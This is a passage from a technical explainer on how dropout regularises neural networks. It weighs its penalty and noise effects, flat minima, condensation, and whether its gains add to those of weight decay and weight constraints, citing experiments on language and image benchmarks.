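These are the best scores on held-out data, with no measure of variation between runs. Using 32 masks instead of one raised perplexity by 15.4 points on Penn Treebank and 7.1 on WikiText-2, so the noise was useful. But even with 32 masks, perplexity was 33 and 46 points lower than with no regularisation. The penalty effect was therefore larger than the noise effect on both collections, and it helped far more than a tuned L2 penalty.

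Averaging over masks might have done harm in some other way, for instance by making the learning rate unsuitable. To rule this out, the team put the noise back. They computed the gradient under two fresh masks and subtracted one from the other. The difference has mean zero and twice the variance of ordinary dropout noise, so multiplying it by

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)}$$

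gives exactly the variance that averaging removed. With four masks, a quarter of the variance is left and this procedure supplies the other three quarters. It restored the performance of ordinary dropout on both collections, which is good evidence that the missing noise had caused the loss.

The "matched noise" in the table comes from a formula instead of masks. The formula gives each hidden unit's output a small random change with mean zero, estimates the effect on the loss to first order, and adds the gradient of that estimate to the update. With eight masks per example, this noise gave perplexities of 74.49 on Penn Treebank and 90.87 on WikiText-2, close to those of ordinary dropout. With the penalty formula, it did slightly better than dropout on Penn Treebank and clearly better on WikiText-2, even though the team set both strengths from the drop rate without tuning them. Each step took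 several times as long as with dropout, so the method is more useful as a test of the explanation than as a replacement for dropout.

The penalty formula only approximates the penalty effect. It beat dropout with 32 masks by about five points on both collections, though the two should have been nearly equal, possibly because the team estimated the penalty by drawing a random word from the network's own predictions, which adds a different kind of noise. Averaging eight such draws changed the scores to 84.27 and 94.73, so this noise may explain some of the gap on WikiText-2 but none of it on Penn Treebank.

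### Larger data sets

The noise effect disappeared on WikiText-103, a much larger collection of about 103 million tokens. Wei and colleagues trained Transformer-XL, a Transformer that carries information over from earlier stretches of text, on the full collection and on a fifth of it.

| Training method | Full data | One fifth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 29.45 | not reported |
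| Dropout, one mask | 23.39 | 46.05 |
| Dropout, two masks | 23.13 | 46.07 |
| Dropout, four masks | 23.14 | 47.40 |

With all the data, dropout lowered perplexity by about six points, and none of that gain depended on the noise that averaging over masks removed. The penalty formula alone reached a perplexity of 24.12. With a fifth of the data, averaging over two masks worked as well as using one, but averaging over four raised perplexity by 1.35 points. On the full data, reducing the noise improved a recurrent network called QRNN, whose perplexity fell from 34.24 with one mask to 32.74 with four.

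Wei and colleagues conclude that the noise effect depends on the size of the data set. The two Transformer-XL columns support this, because they differ only in the amount of data, but that evidence is a single difference of 1.35 points. The contrast with Penn Treebank is much larger, but Transformer-XL also used a drop rate of 0.1 instead of 0.4, which reduces the variance of the mask factors, q/(1 − q), from 0.67 to 0.11. The milder dropout may therefore explain some of the decline in the noise effect. The best reading is that the noise helps when data are scarce and that the penalty effect keeps helping as the data set grows.

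### Flat minima

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question why random updates help. A popular answer is that noise steers training towards flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes barely raise the training loss. The loss on new data has its minima at slightly different weights, and this mismatch should harm a network at a flat minimum less than one at a sharp minimum.

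Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, worked out how noise could have this effect. Gradient descent takes steps of finite length ε, the learning rate, and so doesn't quite follow the slope of the loss. To a good approximation, it follows the slope of the loss plus an extra term. For dropout in the last hidden layer with squared error, that term is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\, E\lVert \nabla L_r \rVert^2 = \frac{\varepsilon}{4}\Big(\lVert \nabla (L+P) \rVert^2 + E\lVert \xi_r \rVert^2\Big).$$

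The last part is the variance of the noise, so training tends to move towards weights where the gradients under different masks agree. The term is small if the learning rate is small. In the single-weight network with w = 1 and ε = 0.01, it is 0.02, compared with a dropout penalty of 1.

The two researchers measured flatness by moving the trained weights in a random direction and recording how fast the training loss rose. On all four tasks they tested, the network with dropout was flatter and more accurate than the one without. Accuracy rose from 98.1 to 98.7 per cent on MNIST, from 59.2 to 60.6 on CIFAR-10, from 34.1 to 54.7 on CIFAR-100, and from 34.7 to 49.3 on a translation task. The baselines were weak, partly because the CIFAR-10 and translation networks were trained on only 2,048 examples.

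A further experiment separated the step-size term from the penalty, and here the noise did little. On 1,000 MNIST images, plain gradient descent reached 79 per cent accuracy, while dropout reached over 88. Adding the dropout penalty to the loss, without any masks, gave almost the same accuracy as dropout. Adding the step-size term instead improved only marginally on plain gradient descent, and the minima it led to were less flat. (Zhang and Xu call both terms "implicit regularization", so their title refers mostly to what Wei and colleagues call the explicit effect.)

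Dropout does seem to find flatter minima, but in these experiments mainly because of its penalty. This doesn't contradict the results on Penn Treebank, because the noise effect may have been too weak to see in the small networks. The step-size term grows with the learning rate, and Zhang and Xu used rates of 0.005 and 0.05 in this experiment, while Wei and colleagues used 30, with a cap on the length of the gradient. But learning rates in such different networks aren't directly comparable.

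There are also general objections to flatness as an explanation. For example, scaling up one ReLU layer's output and scaling down the next layer's weights to compensate can change a network's flatness without changing its predictions or dropout penalty. Suppose the squared error is (ab − 1)², where a and b are the weights of two successive layers. The error is zero both at a = b = 1 and at a = 10, b = 0.1, but the sum of its curvatures in a and b is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. Flatness in this sense therefore can't determine how well a network generalises, and a small dropout penalty doesn't guarantee a flat minimum.

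Zhang and Xu largely avoid this problem by scaling each random direction to the size of the weights it changes. However, their theorem that the penalty pushes a perfectly fitted two-layer network towards flatter minima uses the sum of curvatures, which does depend on the scaling. The other objection is that flatness could be a by-product of whatever improves the predictions. Dropout changes the size and direction of the weights as well as the flatness, and none of these experiments changed flatness while holding everything else fixed.

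### Units that point the same way

Zhang and Xu also propose condensation, in which the incoming weight vectors of many units line up in a few directions. A condensed layer of 1,000 units can compute little more than a layer with a few units, so it has less capacity to fit chance patterns in the sample.

The dropout penalty favours condensation because it grows with the squared contribution of each unit. Suppose two ReLU units must together produce the outputs (2, 2) on two training examples. If one contributes (2, 0) and the other (0, 2), the squared contributions add up to 8. If each contributes (1, 1), they add up to 4. To minimise the penalty, both units must respond to the examples in the same proportions, which they do if their incoming weights point in the same direction. Units in a condensed layer are nearly copies of one another, so losing one has little effect.

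Zhang and Xu proved a related result for two-layer ReLU networks with a single input. If the fitted curve passes through every training point but switches between bending upwards and bending downwards more often than it needs to, some tiny change in the weights lowers the penalty while keeping the fit perfect. The penalty therefore discourages needless wiggles between the data points.

They tested condensation on a network with 1,000 hidden units fitted to a few points from a simple curve. They chose starting weights so large that ordinary training barely changes the units' directions. Without dropout, the units stayed close to their starting directions and the curve oscillated between the points. With a drop rate of only 0.1, the units gathered in a few directions and the curve was smoother. In another test, a two-unit network with six free parameters generated the data. A 1,000-unit network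 with dropout predicted well once it had more than six training examples, while the same network without dropout predicted badly. Dropout also reduced the number of distinct directions in ResNet-18, a residual network, on CIFAR-10.

Units can condense without the noise from dropout masks. The researchers trained a network without dropout for 200,000 steps and then added the penalty to its loss, and the units condensed. Condensation therefore explains the effect of the penalty better than it explains the effect of the noise.

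### Noise in linear regression

Linear regression is a useful test case because we know the average solution exactly. On average, dropout gives a form of ridge regression, but the weights themselves need not settle at that solution.

Suppose two features both equal 1 and the target is 1. At p = 0.5, the average dropout loss is lowest when both weights are 1/3. There, a mask that keeps both features gives a prediction of 4/3, which is too high, so the update lowers both weights. A mask that keeps one feature gives 2/3, which is too low, so the update raises that feature's weight. These updates cancel on average, but each weight keeps varying around 1/3, whereas gradient descent on the ridge loss would settle there. With a learning rate of 0.01, the standard deviation of each weight is about 0.03.

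Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu (2024), in *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models*, proved that the same thing happens in general. If the learning rate is constant and not too large, the weights converge exponentially fast, from any starting point, to a fixed probability distribution around the ridge-type solution. Li and colleagues also cite a proof by Clara and colleagues that for many data sets the variance does not die out during training. It does die out when the features are uncorrelated, because the best weight for each feature then doesn't depend on which others are present.

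This extra variance can't improve the predictions here. The mean of the weights is the ridge-type solution, so the expected squared error on new data is that solution's error plus the variance of the prediction. Averaging the weights over many steps reduces this variance. If dropout noise improves generalisation in neural networks, the reason must be something that linear regression lacks, such as a choice between many solutions that fit the training data equally well.

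### Drifting between perfect solutions

Large networks have that choice, since many settings of their weights give zero training loss. Plain gradient descent stops at the first such setting it reaches. In *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024) studied how noisy training continues after reaching such a setting, in the limit where both the learning rate α and the noise variance σ² become very small. For dropout, σ² is q/(1 − q).

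Training then has two phases. The weights reach the zero-loss set in roughly 1/α steps, and then drift along it over roughly 1/(ασ²) steps. With α = 0.01 and a drop rate of 0.1, these are about 100 and 900 steps. The drift runs downhill on a function that depends on the kind of noise. For DropConnect, which removes single weights, that function reduces to

$$\sum_j L(\text{network without weight } j).$$

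Among the solutions that fit the training data perfectly, DropConnect thus favours those whose training loss rises least when a single weight is removed, summed over all the weights. When the drop rate is very small, the DropConnect penalty is proportional to this sum. In this limit the drift comes entirely from the penalty effect, and the random part of the updates averages out.

Mini-batches also make every update random, but their noise behaves differently from dropout's. The gradient of a random mini-batch equals the gradient of the whole training set on average, so mini-batches add no penalty to the loss. Their noise also vanishes once the network fits every example, because every example's gradient is then zero, whereas a dropout mask still disturbs the output of a perfectly fitted network. Shalova and colleagues accordingly found that mini-batch noise causes no drift over 1/(ασ²) steps,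 or over the longer period of 1/(α²σ²) steps in which random errors in the labels do cause drift. In Zhang and Xu's experiments, batches of two examples made the updates very noisy but produced no clear condensation. Mini-batches may still affect generalisation at the larger learning rates used in practice.

### Very wide networks

In the theory of wide networks, however, the random skipping of updates that Chizat and colleagues found leaves no penalty effect. This skipping occurs in one region of their phase diagram, which describes how two-layer networks behave for every combination of learning rate and keep probability as the width n grows.

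| Learning rate | Keep probability | What remains of dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Random skipping of updates |
| Shrinks | Shrinks at the same rate, but more slowly than 1/n | Random skipping of updates |
| Shrinks | Fixed, or shrinks more slowly than both the learning rate and 1/n | Nothing |
| Shrinks faster than 1/n | Shrinks like 1/n | Penalty |
| Shrinks like 1/n | Shrinks like 1/n | Penalty, skipping and noise in the output |

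The last row rests on an informal argument, and the others on proofs. A keep probability of order 1/n means that only a few units are active at each step, however wide the network is, and a learning rate of order 1/n makes training very slow. The penalty therefore remains only under impractical conditions. Anyone who wants the penalty in such a network can add it directly to the loss, which doesn't require a small learning rate.

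This is because each of the n units in these networks contributes about 1/n of the output. If each contributes exactly 1/n, for a total output of 1, the penalty at p = 0.5 is the sum of the squared contributions, which is also 1/n, or 0.01 for 100 units and 0.0001 for 10,000. The result depends on this scaling. If the contributions were of size 1/√n, with positive and negative ones partly cancelling, their squares would add up to about 1 at any width.

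Chizat and colleagues also traced the effects in the table to the two passes of each training step. In the forward pass, the mask changes the output, which adds noise to the error signal. In the backward pass, it determines which units the optimiser updates. The penalty arises because both passes use the same mask. In the single-weight network at w = 1, the output is too high by 1 when the mask keeps the input. The weight changes only in that case, so it falls on average. With separate masks for the two passes, the weight would change just as often when the output was too low, and the average gradient would be zero.

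The team tested these combinations on two classes of MNIST, with a network of 4,000 hidden units. Masking only the backward pass did almost as well as ordinary dropout. Masking the forward pass as well, with separate masks, did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse. Early in training, the curves for ordinary dropout, backward masks alone and separate masks coincided. Skipping updates therefore explains why dropout sped up early training in this network, and the penalty explains its small remaining advantage later.

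Skipping updates may help because it allows larger steps. With p = 0.5, dropout updates each unit half as often but moves it twice as far. If all units took such large steps at once, the loss might rise. If only a random half take them, the output changes about as much as when every unit takes an ordinary step, and the loss can still fall. This argument assumes that the curvature of the loss comes mostly from the units' combined effect on the output, which Chizat and colleagues describe as typical of neural networks.

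The theorem covers two-layer networks with squared error, trained on the full data set at every step. Transformers differ in all these respects, which may explain why the phase diagram seems to conflict with the WikiText-103 experiment, where the penalty provided nearly all of dropout's benefit in a large Transformer. The theorem still shows that the penalty isn't always the whole explanation. Which effect matters more depends on the width, the scaling of the weights and the learning rate.

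### Early and late dropout

The effect of dropout also changes during training. In *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared a small vision Transformer, ViT-T, trained on ImageNet without dropout and with a drop rate of 0.1. The dropout network had smaller gradients, yet its weights moved farther from their starting point. The researchers suspected that its updates pointed in more consistent directions.

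They checked this by measuring the angles between the gradients of different mini-batches, and between each of these and the gradient of the full network on the whole training set. For about the first 1,000 updates, dropout brought the mini-batch gradients closer to one another and to the whole-data gradient. Over the first 1,500 updates, the average distance from the whole-data gradient was 13.6 per cent lower with the AdamW optimiser and 9.3 per cent lower with plain SGD. After about 1,000 updates the effect reversed, and dropout made the gradients less accurate.

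This result is surprising because dropout adds randomness of its own. Liu and colleagues describe a tradeoff between bias and variance: dropout shifts the average gradient, but early in training it reduces the differences between mini-batches enough to more than compensate. They observed the reduction in variance but did not derive it.

"Dropout Reduces Underfitting" suggests using dropout only at the start of training, a method called early dropout. The method was tested on networks too small to overfit ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, including ViT-T, Mixer-S and Swin-F, which all divide an image into patches.

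| Network | Measure | No dropout | Dropout throughout | Early dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | Accuracy (%) | 73.9 | 67.9 | 74.3 |
| ViT-T | Training loss | 3.443 | 3.885 | 3.394 |
| Mixer-S | Accuracy (%) | 71.0 | 67.1 | 71.3 |
| Mixer-S | Training loss | 3.635 | 4.058 | 3.591 |
| Swin-F | Accuracy (%) | 74.3 | 71.6 | 74.7 |
| Swin-F | Training loss | 3.411 | 3.717 | 3.378 |

Dropout throughout training seriously reduced accuracy, while early dropout improved it by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Early stochastic depth added between 0.2 and 0.9 points on these three networks and a fourth, ConvNeXt-F. Early dropout still added 0.4 points to ViT-T after a better training recipe had raised its accuracy to 76.3 per cent. The training loss fell too, so these small but consistent gains came from learning the training images better, which is not how dropout usually helps. Early dropout's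 benefit has not carried over to language models that pass through their data only once.

For networks that do overfit, Liu and colleagues propose the reverse, late dropout, which starts without dropout and switches it on later. They report that larger models trained this way were more accurate than those trained with dropout throughout. They choose between the methods by checking whether ordinary dropout improves the network's accuracy, which requires a trial run with dropout and one without.

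*A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* derives a schedule like late dropout. It uses control theory to find the keep probability at each moment of training that gives Mori and Mignacco's two-unit student the lowest final error on new data. In each case, the best schedule begins with no dropout and then gradually lowers the keep probability. With more noise in the labels, dropout starts sooner and increases faster. With little label noise, the keep probability stays close to 1 throughout.

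At first, both student units quickly align with the teacher, and dropping either would waste updates. Once this progress slows, the noise the units share matters more, so dropout becomes worthwhile. With label noise of 0.3, the calculated dropout schedule gave a lower final error than a constant keep probability of 0.68.

The calculation neither supports nor refutes early dropout. The student sees one new example at each step, so it has no fixed training set to underfit and no mini-batches whose gradients dropout could align. Liu and colleagues' early dropout addresses underfitting, while the calculated schedule addresses label noise, which does most harm after the student has learned the main pattern.

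## What it means for gains to add up, with tests on small images

To find out whether dropout's gain adds to the gain from a weight penalty, we need four test errors: one with neither method, one with each method alone, and one with both. Suppose the first three are as follows, in per cent.

| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 10 | 9 |
| Dropout | 8 | ? |

Dropout alone saves 2 points and the penalty alone saves 1. If the missing error is 7, the gains are additive, because the two methods together save 3 points. If it is above 7 but no higher than 8, the gains are less than additive. If it is above 8, the methods conflict, and the network would do better with dropout alone. In symbols, the gains are additive when

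$$e_{\text{both}} - e_{\text{dropout}} - e_{\text{penalty}} + e_{\text{neither}} = 0,$$

and a positive value means that the pair does worse than the separate gains would predict. Zhang and colleagues used the same formula to measure interactions between units.

Testing whether the gains add up requires the errors with neither method, with each method alone, and with both. *Do deep nets really need weight decay and dropout?* (2018), for example, compares image networks that have both methods with networks that have neither. Removing both made little difference in some networks and improved others. Little difference could mean that neither method does anything, that one helps as much as the other harms, or that each helps alone but they conflict when combined. The experiment also kept the learning rate and other settings that suited the regularised networks.

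Whether gains add up also depends on whether they are measured in percentage points or as ratios. Suppose the error is 4 per cent with neither method, 2 per cent with either one alone and 1 per cent with both. In points, the gains are less than additive, because each method alone cuts the error by 2 points and the two together cut it by only 3. Fully additive gains would require an error of zero. In ratios, the second method loses none of its effect, because adding it halves the error again. Ratios are often more informative when errors are already small, since a method can only correct mistakes that remain.

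### Shrinking one coefficient twice

The result also depends on whether we choose new strengths for the pair. Suppose the true value of a regression coefficient is 1, and its least-squares estimate is right on average but has a variance of 1. If we multiply the estimate by a shrinkage factor c, its average becomes c and its variance c². The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

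$$(1-c)^2 + c^2.$$

Without shrinkage the error is 1, and the lowest possible error is 0.5, at c = 0.5. If the feature column has a squared length of 1, the earlier formulas for linear regression give c = 0.5 both for an L2 penalty with λ = 1 and for dropout with p = 0.5. When we use both, their penalties add up, and

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda + \frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

| Method | c | Expected squared error |
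|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| L2 penalty, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dropout, p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both, at those strengths | 0.33 | 0.556 |
| Both, retuned to λ = 0.5 and p = 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At their original strengths, the methods conflict because together they shrink the coefficient too far. Retuning removes the conflict but gives no joint gain, because either method alone could already provide all the useful shrinkage.

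The same two methods can look complementary when their strengths are set too low. The penalty alone with λ = 0.25 and dropout alone with p = 0.8 each give c = 0.8 and an error of 0.68. Using both lowers the error to 0.556, but a stronger penalty alone would have lowered it further.

A fair test therefore requires tuning each method alone and then tuning the two together. If the search can set either strength to zero, the pair should do worse than the better single method only by chance. The comparison then shows whether the best pair beats the best single method.

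The gains from two methods can add up in full if the methods restrain different things. Suppose two coefficients each contribute an error of 1, and one method halves only the first error while another halves only the second. The total error is 2 with neither method, 1.5 with either and 1 with both, so the gains add up exactly. Dropout and weight penalties may partly resemble this case. In simulations by Lengerich and colleagues, dropout suppressed false patterns that involve many inputs, while weight decay of a usable strength had only a modest effect on them.

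A weight-decay strength that works in one setting may fail in another. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a small experiment with 40 CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and 40 of trucks. A weight decay of 0.05, tuned earlier for a much smaller network and 12 synthetic images, did not carry over. Validation accuracy was 80.6 per cent with augmentation alone and 77.9 per cent with dropout alone. Augmentation, dropout and weight decay together did better than any one of them, and the book concludes that the methods compound. However, beating the best single method is a weaker result than additive gains, and a full test of three methods needs eight networks, including one for each pair.

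### The same problem in a text network

Conflicts between fixed strengths also occur in real networks. In *A Comparative Study on Regularization Strategies for Embedding-based Neural Networks* (2015), Peng, Mou and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to classify the relationship between two marked entities in a sentence. They had 7,000 training examples and ran each model five times. Without regularisation, validation accuracy was 54.0 per cent.

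They first combined two L2 penalties that act on different parameters, one on the connection weights and the other on the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. The best weight penalty alone gave 61.0 per cent, and the best embedding penalty alone gave 60.9. Using both at those strengths gave 60.6, but weakening them raised the result to 64.0. This was better than either penalty alone, though below the 67.9 per cent that additive gains would have given.

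Combining dropout with the weight penalty did not produce such a gain. Dropout alone raised accuracy by 3.1 points at its best setting. The table shows the results when Peng and colleagues added dropout to weight penalties of three strengths.

| Drop rate | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.0003 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.88 | 59.96 | 61.00 |
| 1/6 | 58.36 | 59.36 | 43.42 |
| 1/3 | 58.22 | 60.00 | 16.60 |

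With the weakest penalty, a drop rate of 1/6 raised accuracy by half a point. With the strongest, it lowered accuracy by nearly 18 points, to 16.6 per cent, which was worse than with no regularisation. The network was probably giving the same answer for every input by then, because several other very strong settings gave exactly the same accuracy. The best result came from the penalty alone. Peng and colleagues call dropout and L2 generally complementary, but they mean that more of one can make up for less of the other, which is closer to what we would expect of substitutes. The layers had only 50 units, which may have put dropout at a disadvantage.

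If two methods partly replace each other, tuning them together should favour mild values of both. *Tandem Blocks in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports grid searches over the dropout rate and the L2 coefficient for several image networks. The best dropout rates were between 0.1 and 0.2, and the best L2 coefficients between 0.0001 and 0.0003. These results fit the prediction, although convolutional networks may need little dropout for other reasons.

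### Dropout beside L2 and max-norm on MNIST

Srivastava and colleagues compared regularisers on MNIST using one network architecture with three hidden layers of 1,024, 1,024 and 2,048 ReLU units. They tuned the regularisation strengths on held-out images. The table gives test errors in per cent.

| Control on the weights | Without dropout | With dropout | Saved by dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | 1.62 | 1.25 | 0.37 |
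| Max-norm constraint | 1.35 | 1.05 | 0.30 |

Dropout reduced the error by slightly more percentage points when added to the L2 penalty than when added to max-norm, but the relative reductions were almost the same, at 22.8 and 22.2 per cent. Two other additions to L2 reduced the error much less. An L1 penalty towards the end of training gave an error of 1.60 per cent, and a penalty that keeps the units' average activity low gave 1.55 per cent.

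The test set is too small to show which of the two reductions in error is larger. With 10,000 images, an error rate of about 1.25 per cent has a standard error of 0.11 points. The reductions differ by only 0.07 points, or seven images. If we treat the four results as independent, that difference has a standard error of about 0.23 points, though the true figure is probably smaller because every network was tested on the same images. On the same calculation, each reduction is about twice its standard error. Both are probably real, especially since dropout also clearly reduced the error in another test of six MNIST architectures, without being tuned separately for each.

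The comparison doesn't include the network with no regulariser or the network with dropout alone. It shows that dropout still helps when added to a tuned weight penalty or constraint, but without those two results we can't tell how much of its usual gain remains. We can't use the often-quoted error of 1.60 per cent for a standard network as the missing no-regulariser result, because it comes from a different architecture with logistic units.

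An earlier thesis may supply one of the missing cells. Srivastava's *Improving Neural Networks with Dropout* (2013) reports the same six error rates but labels the 1.25 per cent network "Dropout", with no mention of L2. If that label is correct, we know the errors for dropout alone, max-norm alone and both together. Their gains would be additive if the unregularised network had an error of 1.25 + 1.35 − 1.05 = 1.55 per cent. With a tuned L2 penalty the error was 1.62 per cent, and the same network without any penalty should do no better. The gains from dropout and max-norm would then be slightly less than additive in points, but again seven images could explain the difference.

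### Why dropout and max-norm went together

Max-norm makes very large learning rates safe. Dropout networks need them, according to Srivastava and colleagues, because different masks produce gradients that partly cancel, which slows training at ordinary step sizes. Larger steps and higher momentum speed it up, but they can make the weights very large if nothing limits them.

The 2012 MNIST networks are an extreme case. Hinton and colleagues started with a learning rate of 10 and multiplied it by 0.998 after each pass through the data, which brought it down to about 0.025 after 3,000 passes. They also multiplied the rate by one minus the momentum. They limited the squared length of each weight vector to 15, or a length of about 3.9. A constant learning rate also improved on ordinary training, but starting high and decreasing the rate worked significantly better.

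An L2 penalty protects less against a bad step than max-norm does. Suppose an update stretches a weight vector to length 50. With a learning rate of 10 and an L2 coefficient of 0.001, the penalty removes 1 per cent of the length at each step. Without other updates, the vector would take about 255 steps to shrink to 3.9, whereas max-norm brings it there at once. A much stronger penalty would act faster, but it would also keep shrinking weights that were already a reasonable size.

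If this explanation is correct, max-norm should matter less when the learning rate is small. Srivastava and colleagues saw this on TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech. They trained dropout networks from random weights with a learning rate of 0.1 and max-norm in every layer. When they started from pretrained weights, they needed a rate of about 0.01 to preserve what the network had learned, and max-norm brought no improvement. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate, because the starting weights also differed.

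Pairing dropout with max-norm also makes it harder to tell how much each contributes. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the improvement over dropout alone to the combination of max-norm, large decaying learning rates and high momentum. The fall in MNIST error from 1.25 to 1.05 per cent may therefore be due as much to a better training schedule as to the limit on the weights.

### House numbers and small photographs

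The 2014 experiments also covered convolutional networks. Their convolutional layers apply the same small filters at every position in an image, and their final layers are fully connected, so each unit receives every output of the previous layer. SVHN, a set of house-number images from Google Street View, has about 600,000 training images and 26,000 test images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The table gives the percentage test errors that Srivastava and colleagues report.

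| Where dropout acts | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3.95 | 15.60 | 43.48 |
| Fully connected layers | 3.02 | 14.32 | 41.26 |
| All layers | 2.55 | 12.61 | 37.20 |

The gains are much larger than the sampling error of the test sets. CIFAR-100 has the largest gain in percentage points, at 6.3, which is a relative reduction in error of 14 per cent. SVHN has the largest relative reduction, at 35 per cent.

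These results do not isolate the effect of dropout. The best SVHN network had a max-norm limit of 4 on all its weights, and Srivastava and colleagues do not say whether the network without dropout had one too. They used the same architecture and drop rates for the CIFAR networks, so those with dropout in all layers probably also had the limit.

The two SVHN steps may also come from different networks. Srivastava's 2013 thesis reports the same errors of 3.95 and 3.02 per cent, but 2.78 instead of 2.55 with dropout in all layers. The thesis network had fewer convolutional filters, lower drop rates in some layers, and max-norm only in the fully connected layers. The figures of 3.95 and 3.02 were probably carried over from that network. If so, extending dropout to the convolutional layers lowered the error by about 0.24 points, and the rest of the 0.47-point drop came from changes to the architecture,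 drop rates and constraint.

For CIFAR-10, Srivastava and colleagues also give a stronger baseline, an error of 14.98 per cent from *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012). That paper used an automatic search to choose nine settings of a three-layer convolutional network. Four of these were weight costs, one for each layer and one for the output weights, so the baseline already had tuned penalties. Dropout in all layers gave an error 2.4 points lower, but in a different network, so the difference does not measure how much dropout adds to a weight penalty. Hinton and colleagues' 2012 result on CIFAR-10 has a similar problem, because their dropout network had an additional layer.

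Better-tuned networks soon beat these results. *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* (2015) describes a search over L2 coefficients, drop rates, learning rate, momentum and several kinds of data augmentation at once. The best networks had errors of 6.37 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 27.4 per cent on CIFAR-100. Tuning everything together is a good way to find an accurate network, but you can't tell from the final error how much each method contributed.

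### Four-way tests with a related constraint

Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, report all four cells for dropout and a constraint similar to max-norm. Their constraint limits how much each layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If an update takes a layer over the limit λ, the method scales down the layer's whole weight matrix, whereas max-norm scales each unit's weights separately. The constraint has three versions, which measure size differently. The ℓ∞ version limits the largest sum of absolute incoming weights of any unit in the layer.

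When dropout is used with weight scaling and p = 0.5, the test network's weights are half as large as the training network's, so a limit of 4 during training becomes a limit of 2 at test time. Gouk and colleagues therefore expect λ to need a higher value with dropout. They warn against simply dividing the best value by the keep probability, because dropout also changes how training proceeds and how much regularisation the network needs.

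The table shows some of their accuracies, converted to test errors in per cent. VGG is a plain convolutional network, and WRN is a wide residual network.

| Data and network | Neither | Dropout | Constraint | Both | Both, if additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WRN (ℓ∞) | 21.70 | 21.26 | 20.94 | 20.30 | 20.50 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG (ℓ2) | 11.61 | 10.45 | 11.02 | 10.30 | 9.86 |
| SVHN, WRN (ℓ1) | 2.08 | 1.79 | 1.94 | 1.87 | 1.65 |
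| CIFAR-100, VGG (ℓ2) | 43.86 | 46.50 | 42.49 | 41.81 | 45.13 |

Gouk and colleagues conclude that the gains from their constraint and other regularisers are often cumulative. For dropout, the best support comes from the wide residual network on CIFAR-100, where the gains were roughly additive with all three versions of the constraint. On CIFAR-10, VGG's gains were less than additive. One likely reason is that the methods overlap, since dropout by itself reduced the size of nearly all of that network's layers on two of the three measures. On SVHN, the methods conflicted, as dropout alone beat dropout combined with any version of the constraint.

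But most of these verdicts are uncertain. The standard error of a single result is about 0.4 points for the wide residual network on CIFAR-100, 0.3 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on SVHN. In the first three rows of the table, the pair's error differs from the additive prediction by no more than 0.5 points, and chance could explain a difference of that size.

Tuning cannot always prevent a conflict between regularisers, because the search may not include a strength of zero. Gouk and colleagues also tested small fully connected networks on ten tabular data sets, and dropout alone significantly reduced accuracy on eight of them. The lowest drop rate they tried was 0.2, so the search could not switch dropout off, and most combinations of dropout and a constraint also reduced accuracy.

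VGG on CIFAR-100 is the only case in the table where the gains depart from additivity by clearly more than the sampling error. Dropout alone raised the error by 2.6 points, but adding it to the ℓ2 constraint lowered the error by 0.7 points. Adding it to the other two versions of the constraint changed the error by about half a point or less. Limiting the weights therefore seems to have removed the harm that dropout did by itself. Large learning rates can't explain this, because Gouk and colleagues trained the VGG networks with and without the constraint on the same schedule, starting from a rate of only 0.0001.

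## Dropout, stochastic depth and weight decay together on CIFAR and ImageNet

In most of the tests on small images, chance could explain why the combined gain differed from the sum of the separate gains. Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) ran a clearer test on ImageNet in *Revisiting ResNets*, training residual networks with and without dropout, each at two strengths of weight decay. Dropout lowered a 50-layer network's accuracy at the usual weight decay and raised it at a lower weight decay.

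### Dropout at two strengths of weight decay

Bello and colleagues trained each network for 350 passes through the data, about four times the standard 90. They applied dropout only to the 2,048 features that feed the final classifier. Their published settings drop a quarter of these features in most networks, a much milder use of dropout than in the 2014 networks that had it in every layer.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs, on roughly 25,000 images held out from the ImageNet training set (about 2 per cent of it). "Augmentation" means RandAugment, which applies random shifts, shears and colour changes to the training images.

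| Network | Other regularisers | Decay 0.00004 | Decay 0.0001 | Effect of stronger decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 78.7 | 79.7 | +1.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Augmentation, label smoothing | 82.3 | 82.4 | +0.1 |
| ResNet-50 | The same and dropout | 82.7 | 82.2 | −0.5 |
| ResNet-200 | None | 81.7 | 82.5 | +0.8 |
| ResNet-200 | Augmentation, label smoothing | 84.9 | 85.2 | +0.3 |
| ResNet-200 | The same, dropout and stochastic depth | 85.5 | 85.3 | −0.2 |

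In ResNet-50 with augmentation and label smoothing, dropout lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points at the stronger weight decay and raises it by 0.4 at the weaker one. The best accuracy with dropout is 82.7%, at the weaker decay, compared with 82.4% without dropout, at the stronger decay.

Bello and colleagues added dropout and stochastic depth together to ResNet-200. The pair improved results by 0.1 points with the stronger weight decay and 0.6 points with the weaker one. The gain was 0.3 points when training with the pair and training without it each used whichever decay worked better. Because the two methods were added together, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from dropout.

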